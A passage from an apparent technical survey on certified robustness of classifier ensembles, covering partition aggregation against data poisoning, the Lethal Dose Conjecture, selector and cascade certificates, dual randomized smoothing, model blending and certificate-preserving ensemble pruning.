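1. Assign each training sample to one of k parts, using a fixed function of the sample's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
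2. Train one member on each part, with a fixed random seed and the samples in a fixed order, so that the same data always produce the same member.
3. Classify new inputs by hard voting.

Inserting or removing a training sample changes one part and therefore at most one member. In the worst case, that member switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n_A votes and the runner-up has n_B, the gap after ρ changes is at least n_A − n_B − 2ρ. The winner is safe as long as the gap stays positive, or reaches zero and the tie rule favours the winner. The certificate therefore covers

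ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t)/2⌋

changes, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 members cast 150 votes for one label, 60 for another and 40 for the rest, so the top two labels are 90 votes apart. Changing 45 members could produce a tie at 105 votes each, so the certificate covers 45 changed members if the winner takes ties and 44 if it doesn't. Altering an existing sample counts as a removal and an insertion, which may affect two members, so the certificate covers 22 altered samples either way.

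The size of each alteration doesn't matter, because the proof allows the attacker to control a changed member completely. The certificate covers only changes to the training data. The vote gap gives no protection against someone who alters the input, because that affects all 250 members at once. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the protection to backdoor attacks, which poison the training data so that a pattern in the input triggers a chosen label. The extension holds only if the pattern wouldn't trigger that label without the poisoning.

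### More members and less data for each

With k members, the certificate can cover at most k/2 changes, even if the vote is unanimous. Adding members raises this limit, but each member then learns from a smaller part of the data and makes more mistakes, which narrows the gap in votes. The last column below gives the number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy is 50%. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs.

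| Data | Members | Training images per member | Accuracy of one member | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
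| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

On MNIST, a member can learn something useful from 20 images, so adding members increases robustness with a small loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 members to 250 lowers both robustness and clean accuracy. The median certificate falls from 9 changes, which corresponds to a vote gap of about 36% of the members, to 5 changes, a gap of about 4%. It falls because the gap, as a share of the members, shrinks by a larger factor than the number of members grows. The larger ensemble can still certify some easy images against more than 25 changes, which is impossible with 50 members.

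The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can change only labels. In this setting, Levine and Feizi train every member on all the images without their labels, plus the labels for its own part of the training set. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 91% with 50 members and still 89% with 1,000. With 1,000 members, half of the test images are certified against 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can also alter the training images.

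Similar training helps when labels are very scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), clean accuracy on a network of linked documents fell to just over 20% when the data was split into 100 parts. Training the members on their own confident predictions and a related method generally restored it to between 70% and 80%. When the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could be split into only about 10 parts, and hardly any certified accuracy remained against even one change.

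### Tighter counting

The vote count assumes that one changed sample can change a member's vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, call this the unit-cost assumption and point out that it is often too pessimistic. Suppose that, in the example with 250 members, the attacker must change at least three of a member's samples to change its vote. If the winner takes ties, the attacker must change 46 votes to overturn the result, which requires changing at least 138 samples. The certificate therefore rises from 45 changed samples to 137.

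*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed training labels each ensemble member can withstand when the members are very wide networks. With robust members, splitting the training data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into many small ones. This suggests that some of the accuracy lost to heavy partitioning is avoidable because it comes from a crude proof.

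*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) proposes another refinement, Finite Aggregation, which uses each sample to train several members. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the resulting improvement as slight.

### Separate features for each member

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features among the members instead of the samples. Each member sees every training sample but only its own features, so changing one feature affects at most one member, whether the attacker changes it in the input, the training data or both. The certificate is again half the vote gap, but it now counts features. It holds even if the attacker changes those features in every training sample, which suits cases where one compromised sensor supplies one feature. The basic guarantee assumes that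 the training labels are intact.

The trade-off again depends on the number of members. With 25 members on CIFAR-10, each receives about 41 of the 1,024 pixels, and certified accuracy is 76% for one altered pixel, 53% for 8 and 25% for 12, the most that 25 votes can certify against. With 115 members, each receives about 9 pixels, and certified accuracy is 61% for one altered pixel, 51% for 10 and 29% for 30. The smaller ensemble therefore has higher certified accuracy only when attackers can alter fewer than about eight pixels.

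Splitting the features also keeps members from using relationships between features assigned to different members, so the choice of split matters. With 25 members and 8 altered pixels, a split that gave each member pixels spaced evenly across the image certified 53% of images, while a random split certified 43%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compare feature partitioning with randomised ablation, a relative of smoothing that hides most of the pixels at random and takes a vote. The best version of randomised ablation certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 10 altered pixels, with 65% clean accuracy. Feature partitioning matched that certificate with 75% clean accuracy. At the settings that gave each method its best median certificate (13 pixels for feature partitioning and 10 for randomised ablation), feature partitioning certified an image about 740 times faster. Randomised ablation also covers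 only altered inputs.

For forests, Calzavara and colleagues divide the features into 2b + 1 groups and train one tree on each. An attacker who alters b features can affect at most b trees, leaving a majority untouched. To improve accuracy, they repeat this with new random groups until the forest has about 100 trees. The proportions stay the same, so a majority of the trees still remains unaffected. But some of those trees may have been wrong to begin with, so the vote can still change. Their results on a spam dataset with 57 features were these:

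| Forest | Accuracy with no attack | 1 altered feature | 2 altered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Feature groups, b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
| Feature groups, b = 2 | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| Feature groups, b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

Raising b from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by five points. It raises accuracy against two altered features by five points but does not improve accuracy against one altered feature.

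### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on every defence against poisoned training data. The limit depends on n, the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learning method needs to classify a particular input correctly with some fixed probability. The conjecture is that, with N training samples, an attacker can reduce any defence to guessing on that input by inserting and removing a number of samples proportional to N/n. The intuition is that if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random set of n will contain one poisoned sample on average.

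They prove the rule in three special cases. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups to k labels. It needs on the order of k clean samples, and poisoning a share of the data on the order of 1/k defeats any defence. In the second, the inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to memorise each one. In the third, each class follows a Gaussian distribution of the same shape. For real images, the rule remains a conjecture.

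If the conjectured limit holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is close to the best possible defence. When N samples are split into N/n parts of n samples each, its certificate covers about (Δ/2)(N/n) changes, where Δ is the gap between the top two labels as a share of the votes. This has the same form as the conjectured limit. However, the constant of proportionality is unknown, and so is the most data-efficient method for a real task. The conjecture therefore gives no numerical limit for CIFAR-10, and a better defence could still beat current certificates by a large factor.

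It implies that better use of data should increase robustness. Wang and colleagues tested this by training members on more varied distortions of their images. On CIFAR-10, members then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the ensemble could have twice as many of them. The number of poisoned samples it could withstand roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, that number more than tripled.

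The conjecture treats each input separately, as if the attacker could poison the training data anew for each one. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this may overstate the danger from an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, since one set of poisoned samples has to work against many inputs at once. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracies rest on the same assumption, so an ensemble's accuracy after any single poisoning attack within the limit may be higher than its certified accuracy.

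## Sending each input to an accurate or a robust model

Most of the designs so far use the same models and the same noise level for every input. This lowers clean accuracy unnecessarily, because a smoothed classifier has to label noisy copies even of inputs that it cannot certify. If an ordinary model labeled those inputs instead, clean accuracy could rise without any loss of certified accuracy. But the choice of model would then depend on the input, so an attacker could try to change it.

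### A selector with its own certificate

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, introduced an architecture called ACE, which has three parts. The core network is an ordinary model with high clean accuracy, and the certification network is a smaller one trained so that its labels are easy to certify. A selector S(x), which is either 0 or 1, decides which of them answers:

F(x) = S(x) · F_certify(x) + (1 − S(x)) · F_core(x).

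The selector comes in two versions. One is a separate network that predicts whether an input will be easy to certify. The other uses only the entropy of the certification network's output, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability. If the entropy is below a chosen threshold, the selector uses the certification network's prediction.

Both the certification network's label and the selector's choice need a certificate. Suppose the label is safe up to a radius of 0.5, but an alteration of size 0.1 flips the selector. The core network then answers, and it might give any label. The combined certificate therefore covers only the smaller of the two radii. Inputs that go to the core network normally get no certificate. The published code, eth-sri's *ACE*, can also try to certify the core network, but the developers recommend turning this off because it is usually neither feasible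 nor successful.

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 2/255, ACE reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about 25 points higher than that of Zhang and colleagues' weighted ensemble at the same limit, but its certified accuracy was 23 points lower.

### Selection with smoothing

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, adapted the idea to randomised smoothing under the name ACES. Both the selector and the certification network become smoothed classifiers, while the core network runs once on the unaltered input. The procedure applies CERTIFY twice, allowing each run half of the usual error probability:

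1. If the selector confidently chooses the certification network and that network's vote is also clear, return its label with the smaller of the two radii.
2. If the selector confidently chooses the core network, return the core network's label with a radius of zero.
3. If neither case applies, return a label with a radius of zero if the core network and a clear vote of the certification network agree on it. Otherwise abstain.

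The entropy rule worked better here than a separate selection network, the reverse of the result in ACE. It also lets users change the threshold after training without rerunning the networks. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. Entropy is scaled from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0 sends every input to the core network and a threshold of 1 sends every input to the smoothed one.

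| Entropy threshold | Sent to the smoothed network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.2 | 63.8% | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 78.0% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 34.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 raises clean accuracy by 11.6 points and reduces certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by only 3 points, a much better trade-off than reducing the noise usually gives. Lowering the threshold further gives a worse trade-off. The step from 0.2 to 0.1 raises clean accuracy by 4.6 points but reduces certified accuracy by 7.6 points.

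A perfect selector would do better still by sending the smoothed network exactly the 42.2% of images that this network labels correctly and certifies at radius 1.0. Clean accuracy would then be at least 83.4%, with no loss of certified accuracy at that radius. The real selector does worse partly because entropy doesn't perfectly predict which images the network can certify, and partly because small perturbations can often change the selector's choice. At a threshold of 0.1, it sends 45.0% of images to the smoothed network, but that choice is certified at radius 1.0 for only 31.8%.

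Selection also allows combinations of clean and certified accuracy that no single smoothed network in the comparison reached. Among networks with consistency training, the one with the highest clean accuracy, 63.6%, used σ = 0.25. It can't certify any images at radius 2.0. ACES with a σ = 1.0 certification network had 66.8% clean accuracy and certified 22.6% of images at that radius.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the diffusion denoiser of Carlini and colleagues certified far more ImageNet images at radius 1.0 with similar clean accuracy. But ACES could use a diffusion denoiser in place of an older certification network.

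### Why a simple cascade is unsound

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order instead of using a selector to choose one. It returns the label and certificate from the first member that can certify the input. If no member can, it returns the last member's label without a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that a cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificates are true, so the large gains in certified accuracy that cascades appeared to give may not be real.

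For example, suppose two traffic detectors look only at a packet count, and an attacker can change the count by up to 2. Detector 1 labels counts up to 10 "malicious" and higher counts "harmless". Detector 2 does the same with a cutoff of 14. Each detector has a certificate for an input when it gives the same label to every count within 2 of that input.

| Packet count | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Cascade |
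|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | malicious, certified | malicious, certified | malicious, certified |
| 10 | malicious | malicious, certified | malicious, certified |
| 12 | harmless | malicious, certified | malicious, certified |
| 13 | harmless, certified | malicious | harmless, certified |
| 14 | harmless, certified | malicious | harmless, certified |

At a count of 12, detector 1 has no certificate because the attacker could reach 10, so the cascade returns detector 2's label, "malicious", which has a valid certificate. If the attacker adds one packet, detector 1 has a certificate for "harmless" at the new count of 13, and the cascade returns that label instead. Detector 2 still labels the input "malicious", but the cascade no longer uses its output. The cascade has a certificate at every possible count, but its label changes between 12 and 13, so those certificates cannot all be valid.

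In ACE's terms, the cascade selects a member by checking which certificates exist, and nobody has certified that this selection stays the same.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this flaw. It searches within the limit for an input that one member certifies with a different label and no earlier member certifies. Alternatively, it looks for an input that the last member mislabels and no earlier member certifies. They tested the attack on 15 cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018. The table shows six of these cascades, with false certificates given as a share of the inputs that the cascade labelled correctly and claimed to certify.

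| Data and limit | Best member's certified accuracy | Cascade's claimed certified accuracy | False certificates found | Cascade's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, L2 1.58 | 44.0% | 74.5% | 52.0% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
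| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

Across all 15 cascades, the share of false certificates ranged from 2.7% to 88.9%. These figures are lower bounds, since a stronger attack might find more.

Mangal and colleagues also state that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best member, but their results show this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 cascades may well be more robust than their best members, but no one can tell from their certificates.

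### The repair by voting

Their repair extends the majority rule from the previous section to members with fixed weights. The label with the most weight wins. The ensemble has a certificate only if the members certified for the winning label outweigh all the uncertified members plus the members certified for any one rival label. The uncertified members count against the winning label because they might all switch to the strongest rival. In the packet example with equal weights, at a count of 12, detector 2 has half the weight and the uncertified detector 1 has the other half, so the ensemble correctly gets no certificate.

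A majority vote can in principle certify more inputs than any of its members. Suppose three members each certify 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two of them certify each of the first 75. The vote then certifies those 75 inputs.

Weighted voting brought almost no improvement in practice. Wong and colleagues trained each later network on the inputs that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so the networks rarely certified the same input. With equal weights, one MNIST ensemble's certified accuracy fell to 0.01%. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, nearly all the weight usually went to one network, and the ensemble performed the same as that network alone.

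They also trained networks independently on all the data, but these overlapped too much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an equal vote of three of them had 62.8% clean and 43.5% certified accuracy, compared with 60.9% and 46.4% for the best single network. The repair makes the certificates valid but loses the improvement that made cascades attractive.

### When the noise level depends on the input

A smoothed classifier can also use a different noise level for each input. An image that is easy to recognise under heavy noise can have a large certified radius with σ = 1.0, while another may be recognisable only with σ = 0.25. An obvious scheme is to try several levels and keep the one that gives the largest radius.

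This scheme has the same flaw as a cascade. Suppose σ = 0.5 gives an input the label "cat" with a radius of 0.6. At an altered input 0.3 away, σ = 0.5 must still give "cat", but σ = 0.25 might give "dog" with a larger radius than σ = 0.5 gives "cat" there. The scheme would then switch to σ = 0.25 and answer "dog", even though the altered input is within the radius it had certified for "cat".

The fixed-noise proof fails here because it compares two noise clouds of the same width. When the widths differ, the clouds can separate almost completely, even if their centres barely move. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, which rarely varies by more than 1. With σ = 0.55, the distance is about 30.5. A base classifier could therefore give one label throughout most of the first cloud and another throughout most of the second. As Sun and colleagues explain, Súkeník and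 colleagues had found that a proof of this type allows only very small changes in σ between inputs.

Other researchers avoided the problem by storing a region around each test input and keeping σ constant within it. The classifier's answer then depends on which inputs it processed earlier, and the classifier can't process inputs in parallel.

Dual Randomized Smoothing, which Sun and colleagues introduced in December 2025, requires only that σ stays constant near the input. If σ is the same within a distance R_σ of x, the classifier behaves there exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with fixed noise. If the ordinary certificate at x has radius R_c, the label is certified up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

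### The two stages

The first stage is a smoothed classifier whose labels are noise levels, which are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10. It chooses a level using its own fixed noise of σ = 1.0, and CERTIFY gives the radius R_σ within which that choice can't change. The second stage smooths the image classifier with the chosen noise and runs CERTIFY again to get R_c, the radius for the predicted class.

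Each stage may use half of the allowed error probability, which reduces the radius only slightly. In one example with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the first stage, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies to save time. They turn the resulting radii R_i into target probabilities:

y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j).

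If the certified radii at the three noise levels are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle level gets a target of 0.71. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 0.36, because choosing the wrong level would shrink the radius by only 0.1. A consistency penalty makes the choice of level more stable under noise. The last step fine-tunes the image classifier with the noise levels that the first stage assigns.

### What the variable noise gains

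The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies. The first four rows use the same diffusion denoiser and classifier, without fine-tuning. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that certifies the input.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
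| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, three levels | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing beats Multiscale at every radius here except zero. Sun and colleagues report relative improvements of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, or about six percentage points each.

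Dual smoothing compares much less favorably with fixed noise. Without fine-tuning, at least one fixed level beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table. Even after fine-tuning, it does worse than an ordinary classifier with σ = 0.5 at every radius up to 1.25. It does offer some protection at large radii, where σ = 0.5 certifies nothing, with far better clean accuracy than σ = 1.0.

ImageNet results are similar. The fine-tuned version had 74.0% certified accuracy at radius 0, 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. Fixed noise of σ = 0.5 gave 74.4%, 52.4% and 0%. At radius 2.0, both fixed noise of σ = 1.0 (24.0%) and Multiscale (25.2%) did better than dual smoothing.

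Using fewer noise levels works better for moderate attacks. With only 0.25 and 0.5 available and no fine-tuning, dual smoothing on CIFAR-10 certified 78.4% at radius 0, 48.4% at 0.5 and 25.9% at 1.0. Fixed noise of σ = 0.5 gave 73.5%, 49.5% and 28.6%. Dual smoothing therefore improves the trade-off for a defender who values clean accuracy, since it gains about five points at radius 0 and loses one to three at the larger radii. Adding a fourth level, 0.75, to the original three lowered certified accuracy at every radius, perhaps because the first stage then has more boundaries where a small perturbation can change its choice.

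Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 seconds with fixed noise. Multiscale averaged 20.2 seconds but needed up to 42.2 seconds for images that went through all three levels. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 20 hours on one graphics card. For ImageNet, just certifying the training images at each level took about 42 hours on 128 cards.

The second stage can also use a different classifier for each noise level, since the proof doesn't require the same classifier at every level. Dual smoothing then becomes a version of ACES with more than two options, all of which can give certificates.

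### Blending two models

Instead of choosing one model, a classifier can average an accurate model's output with a robust model's. The method of Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, gives each label i the score

(1 − α) · g_i(x) + α · h_i(x),

where g_i and h_i are the probabilities from the standard and the robust model, and α is the robust model's weight. Averaging similar networks helps by reducing variance, but this blend relies on a difference in confidence. Robust models tend to be much less confident when they are wrong. With α = 0.8, suppose the robust model prefers a wrong label by 0.1 and the standard model prefers the right one by 0.9. The blend favours the right label by 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10.

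The same arithmetic bounds the effect of an attack. At worst, the attacker makes the standard model give a rival label probability 1, which adds 1 − α to that label's blended probability. The blend still keeps its label if the robust model's lead stays above (1 − α)/α everywhere within the limit. This threshold is 0.25 for α = 0.8 and 0.67 for α = 0.6. At α = 0.5 or below, no lead is large enough. Bai and colleagues blend probabilities because raw scores have no upper limit, so an attack on the standard model could outweigh any lead.

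If the robust model is a smoothed classifier, its vote share for the label has to stay above 1/(2α) instead of one half. The fixed-noise argument then gives a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2α))).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.95, the certified radius is 0.82 for the robust model alone, 0.66 when blending with α = 0.8, and 0.34 with α = 0.6. An input with p_A = 0.6 has a small radius under the robust model alone but none at α = 0.8. The blend therefore loses certificates on hard inputs first, much as ACES does.

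A fixed blend has a certificate only if the robust model has one with a large enough lead. Many robust models are adversarially trained and have no certificate, so Bai and colleagues can only estimate their lead by attacking them.

Their full method, adaptive smoothing, lets α vary by input. A third network raises α when it detects signs of an attack. They prove that some function α(x) would make the blend correct whenever either model is correct, provided that inputs with different labels are far enough apart. But the function in the proof uses the true label, so the theorem doesn't show how to find such a function in practice.

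On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing reached 85.2% clean accuracy and 38.7% empirical robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any model then on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. An attacker can target the third network to lower α. Bai and colleagues trained the network against such attacks, but found it robust only to the types it had trained on.

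Setting a minimum for α above one half restores the guarantee. The certificate for a fixed blend at that minimum holds whatever the third network outputs, because a larger α only reduces the lead required of the robust model. A later method trains a single new network to imitate an accurate model and a robust one. The blending proof doesn't apply to that network, so it would need its own certificate.

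## Removing members from a trained ensemble of networks

Selectors and blends keep every model and decide how much to rely on each one for a given input. Ensemble pruning instead removes some members from a trained ensemble once, before deployment. The smaller ensemble runs faster, and it can also have higher certified accuracy if the removed members were usually right but easy to fool.

Suppose a defender has trained n members and needs certified accuracy of at least T at radius r. The pruning problem is to find the subset S of members that

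maximises clean accuracy(S), subject to certified accuracy at r(S) ≥ T.

RobBoost can give members zero weight, which removes them, but it tries to increase certified margins and has no target for certified accuracy.

### An example with five members

This example has five members that vote between two labels. It uses the earlier majority certificate, which requires more than half of the members to have certificates for the same label. In this table, "certified" means that the member's label is correct and certified, and "correct" means that it is correct but uncertified.

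| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | certified | certified | certified | correct | correct |
| Input 2 | certified | certified | correct | correct | wrong |
| Input 3 | wrong | wrong | correct | correct | correct |

The full ensemble labels all three inputs correctly, but only input 1 has a majority of certified members. Removing D and E leaves two certified members out of three on input 2, which gives the ensemble a certificate on that input. On input 3, however, A and B now outvote C, and the ensemble's label is wrong.

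| Members kept | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| A, B, C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| A, C, D | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| C, D, E | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the target is two-thirds, the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. No member is certified on input 3, so the ensemble has to certify inputs 1 and 2. Certifying input 2 requires A, B or both to make up more than half of the ensemble, and both are wrong on input 3. (A alone would score the same as A, B and C here, but three inputs are too few to show the benefit of voting.)

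The example also shows why a simple search can fail. Removing any one member leaves four, so a certificate needs three certified members. No single removal certifies input 2, so a search that removes one member at a time and stops when certified accuracy doesn't rise would keep all five.

### Why nobody tries every subset

An ensemble of n members has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets, which is 31 for five members, 1,023 for ten and over a trillion for 40. With the majority certificate, a defender can certify each member once and then only count votes for each subset. Checking every subset is therefore manageable with ten members but not with 40.

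Averaging the members' scores makes the problem much harder, because each subset is a different large network that needs its own proofs. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) wanted to choose five networks out of ten, which gives 252 possible ensembles. When they tried to verify whole ensembles of five on MNIST, 35% of the queries were still unfinished after 24 hours. At that rate, checking all 252 ensembles on 200 images would use about 48 years of computer time on the unfinished queries alone.

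### Finding members that fail together

Amir and colleagues therefore look at pairs of members. They start from agreement points, inputs that all the networks label the same way, and keep only those labeled correctly. Two members have a mutual error near an agreement point if a single alteration within the attacker's L-infinity limit makes both wrong, even if their wrong labels differ.

To look for a mutual error, the two networks are connected to a shared input and the combined network is passed to Marabou, a verification program. Marabou either finds an alteration that fools both networks or proves that none exists. A typical MNIST query took a few seconds, and only about 1% ran out of time, even though the time limit was two hours instead of 24.

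A pair's mutual error score is the share of agreement points near which the pair has a mutual error. A member's uniqueness score is 1 minus the average of its scores with the other members. If a member's scores with the other four are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.2 and its uniqueness score is 0.8.

The search then works as follows:

1. Start with any five of the ten networks.
2. Find a member with a low uniqueness score.
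3. Try each unused network in its place and compute that network's uniqueness score with the other four members.
4. If the best candidate scores higher than the current member, swap them and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Every swap reduces the total number of mutual errors near the chosen points, so the search must end. But it may stop at an ensemble that no single swap improves, even if a better one exists. The method also solves only part of the pruning problem, because the ensemble stays the same size and the search has no target for certified accuracy.

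### What the swaps achieved

The ten MNIST networks were very small, with one hidden layer of 30 units, and had clean accuracies between 96.3% and 96.6%. Amir and colleagues used 200 agreement points, all images of the digit 0, and six attack limits from 0.01 to 0.06. In the first ensemble of five, the member with the highest clean accuracy also had the lowest uniqueness score at most of these limits, so choosing members by clean accuracy would have kept it. At a limit of 0.04, its uniqueness score was 37%, while the network that replaced it scored 72%.

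They then verified the old and new ensembles on 200 random test images. Replacing either of two weak members raised robust accuracy, and the new ensemble was provably robust on nearly every image where the old one had been. In a reverse experiment, replacing strong members of the second ensemble with a weak one lowered robust accuracy. They call these changes significant but show them only in a chart, and the exact size of the gain is uncertain because many queries did not finish.

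Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original in all these experiments. An appendix gives the new ensembles' accuracies as 97.7% to 98.7%, which is not quite consistent with that range given originals of 97.8% and 97.3%, but neither set of figures indicates a meaningful loss. Amir and colleagues do report a slight negative correlation between robust and clean accuracy.

On Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images, two successive swaps also raised robust accuracy and kept clean accuracy within 0.17 points of the original. The agreement points were all images of coats, and robustness on coats didn't imply robustness on other clothes. Amir and colleagues therefore recommend choosing agreement points whose labels are as varied as those in the training data.

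Searching for mutual errors with attacks takes less computation than verification, but attacks miss many of them. Across 108,000 queries on both datasets, the verifier Marabou found 49,978 mutual errors, and the best of three attacks found 27,703. The average uniqueness scores of the two MNIST ensembles were 83% and 93% when computed with that attack, but 55% and 77% when computed with verification.

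### From shared errors to a certificate

The method guarantees fewer mutual errors only near the 200 chosen points, and even there the ensemble may not be more robust. These ensembles average their members' scores, so one confident member can outweigh the rest, as in the earlier malware example. The ensemble can therefore be wrong even where no two members are wrong together.

Hard voting would allow a stronger conclusion. Suppose five members all label an input correctly. If an alteration could fool three of them at once, every pair among those three would have a mutual error. So if every group of three members contains a pair without a mutual error, at most two members can be wrong at any altered input, and the vote is certified.

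The published scores aren't strict enough for a certificate, which would have to cover every wrong label and treat unfinished queries as possible errors. To save time, Amir and colleagues checked only whether each network would switch to its runner-up label, and they counted an unfinished query as showing no mutual error.

### Pruning without changing any label

Another approach is to remove only members that make no difference to the ensemble's labels. If three trees vote between two labels with weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first tree always determines the result, so the other two are unnecessary.

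*Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIPE, which prunes tree ensembles without changing the labels they assign. It removes trees and reweights the rest, alternating between two programs. The pruner finds a small set of weights that reproduces the original labels on a finite list of inputs. The oracle then searches the entire input space for an input on which the original and pruned ensembles disagree. If it finds one, that input joins the list and the pruner runs again. If it proves that none exists, the two ensembles give every input the same label.

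The process always finishes because trees divide the input space into a finite number of regions, each with a constant label. Finding the smallest ensemble that makes identical predictions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A faster version of the pruner minimises the sum of the weights instead of the number of trees. With 50 trees, it produced ensembles of the same size as those from the exact version on 10 of 11 datasets.

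How many trees FIPE can remove depends heavily on the type of ensemble. It kept between 10 and 151 trees on average, depending on the dataset, from ensembles of 1,000 trees built by AdaBoost, a boosting method. On a spam dataset it kept 148, with clean accuracy unchanged at 94.6%. It kept only 19 of 50 deeper gradient-boosted trees on one dataset but couldn't remove any on another.

Emine and colleagues also tested three ordinary pruning methods at the same ensemble sizes. The two better ones reproduced the original label on 83% to 88% of test inputs and lost about four to seven points of clean accuracy. These methods do not adjust weights the way FIPE does, which probably explains part of the difference.

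FIPE removes members without changing the ensemble's predicted label at any possible input, so every certificate about that label remains valid, for any norm and any radius. This is also true if the ensemble is the base classifier in a smoothed classifier, since every noisy copy gets the same label as before. The scores may change, however, so if a detector flags samples above a chosen score, or a selector uses the entropy of the scores, its certificates need a new proof.

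For the same reason, FIPE can't make an ensemble more robust. It could still raise measured certified accuracy, because some proofs that are too slow for the full ensemble may finish on the smaller one.

### Preserving labels only on likely inputs

FIPE also has to preserve labels on inputs that could never occur. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, one such input describes a person with both no prior offences and more than three. *PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) removes more trees by ignoring unlikely inputs like this one.

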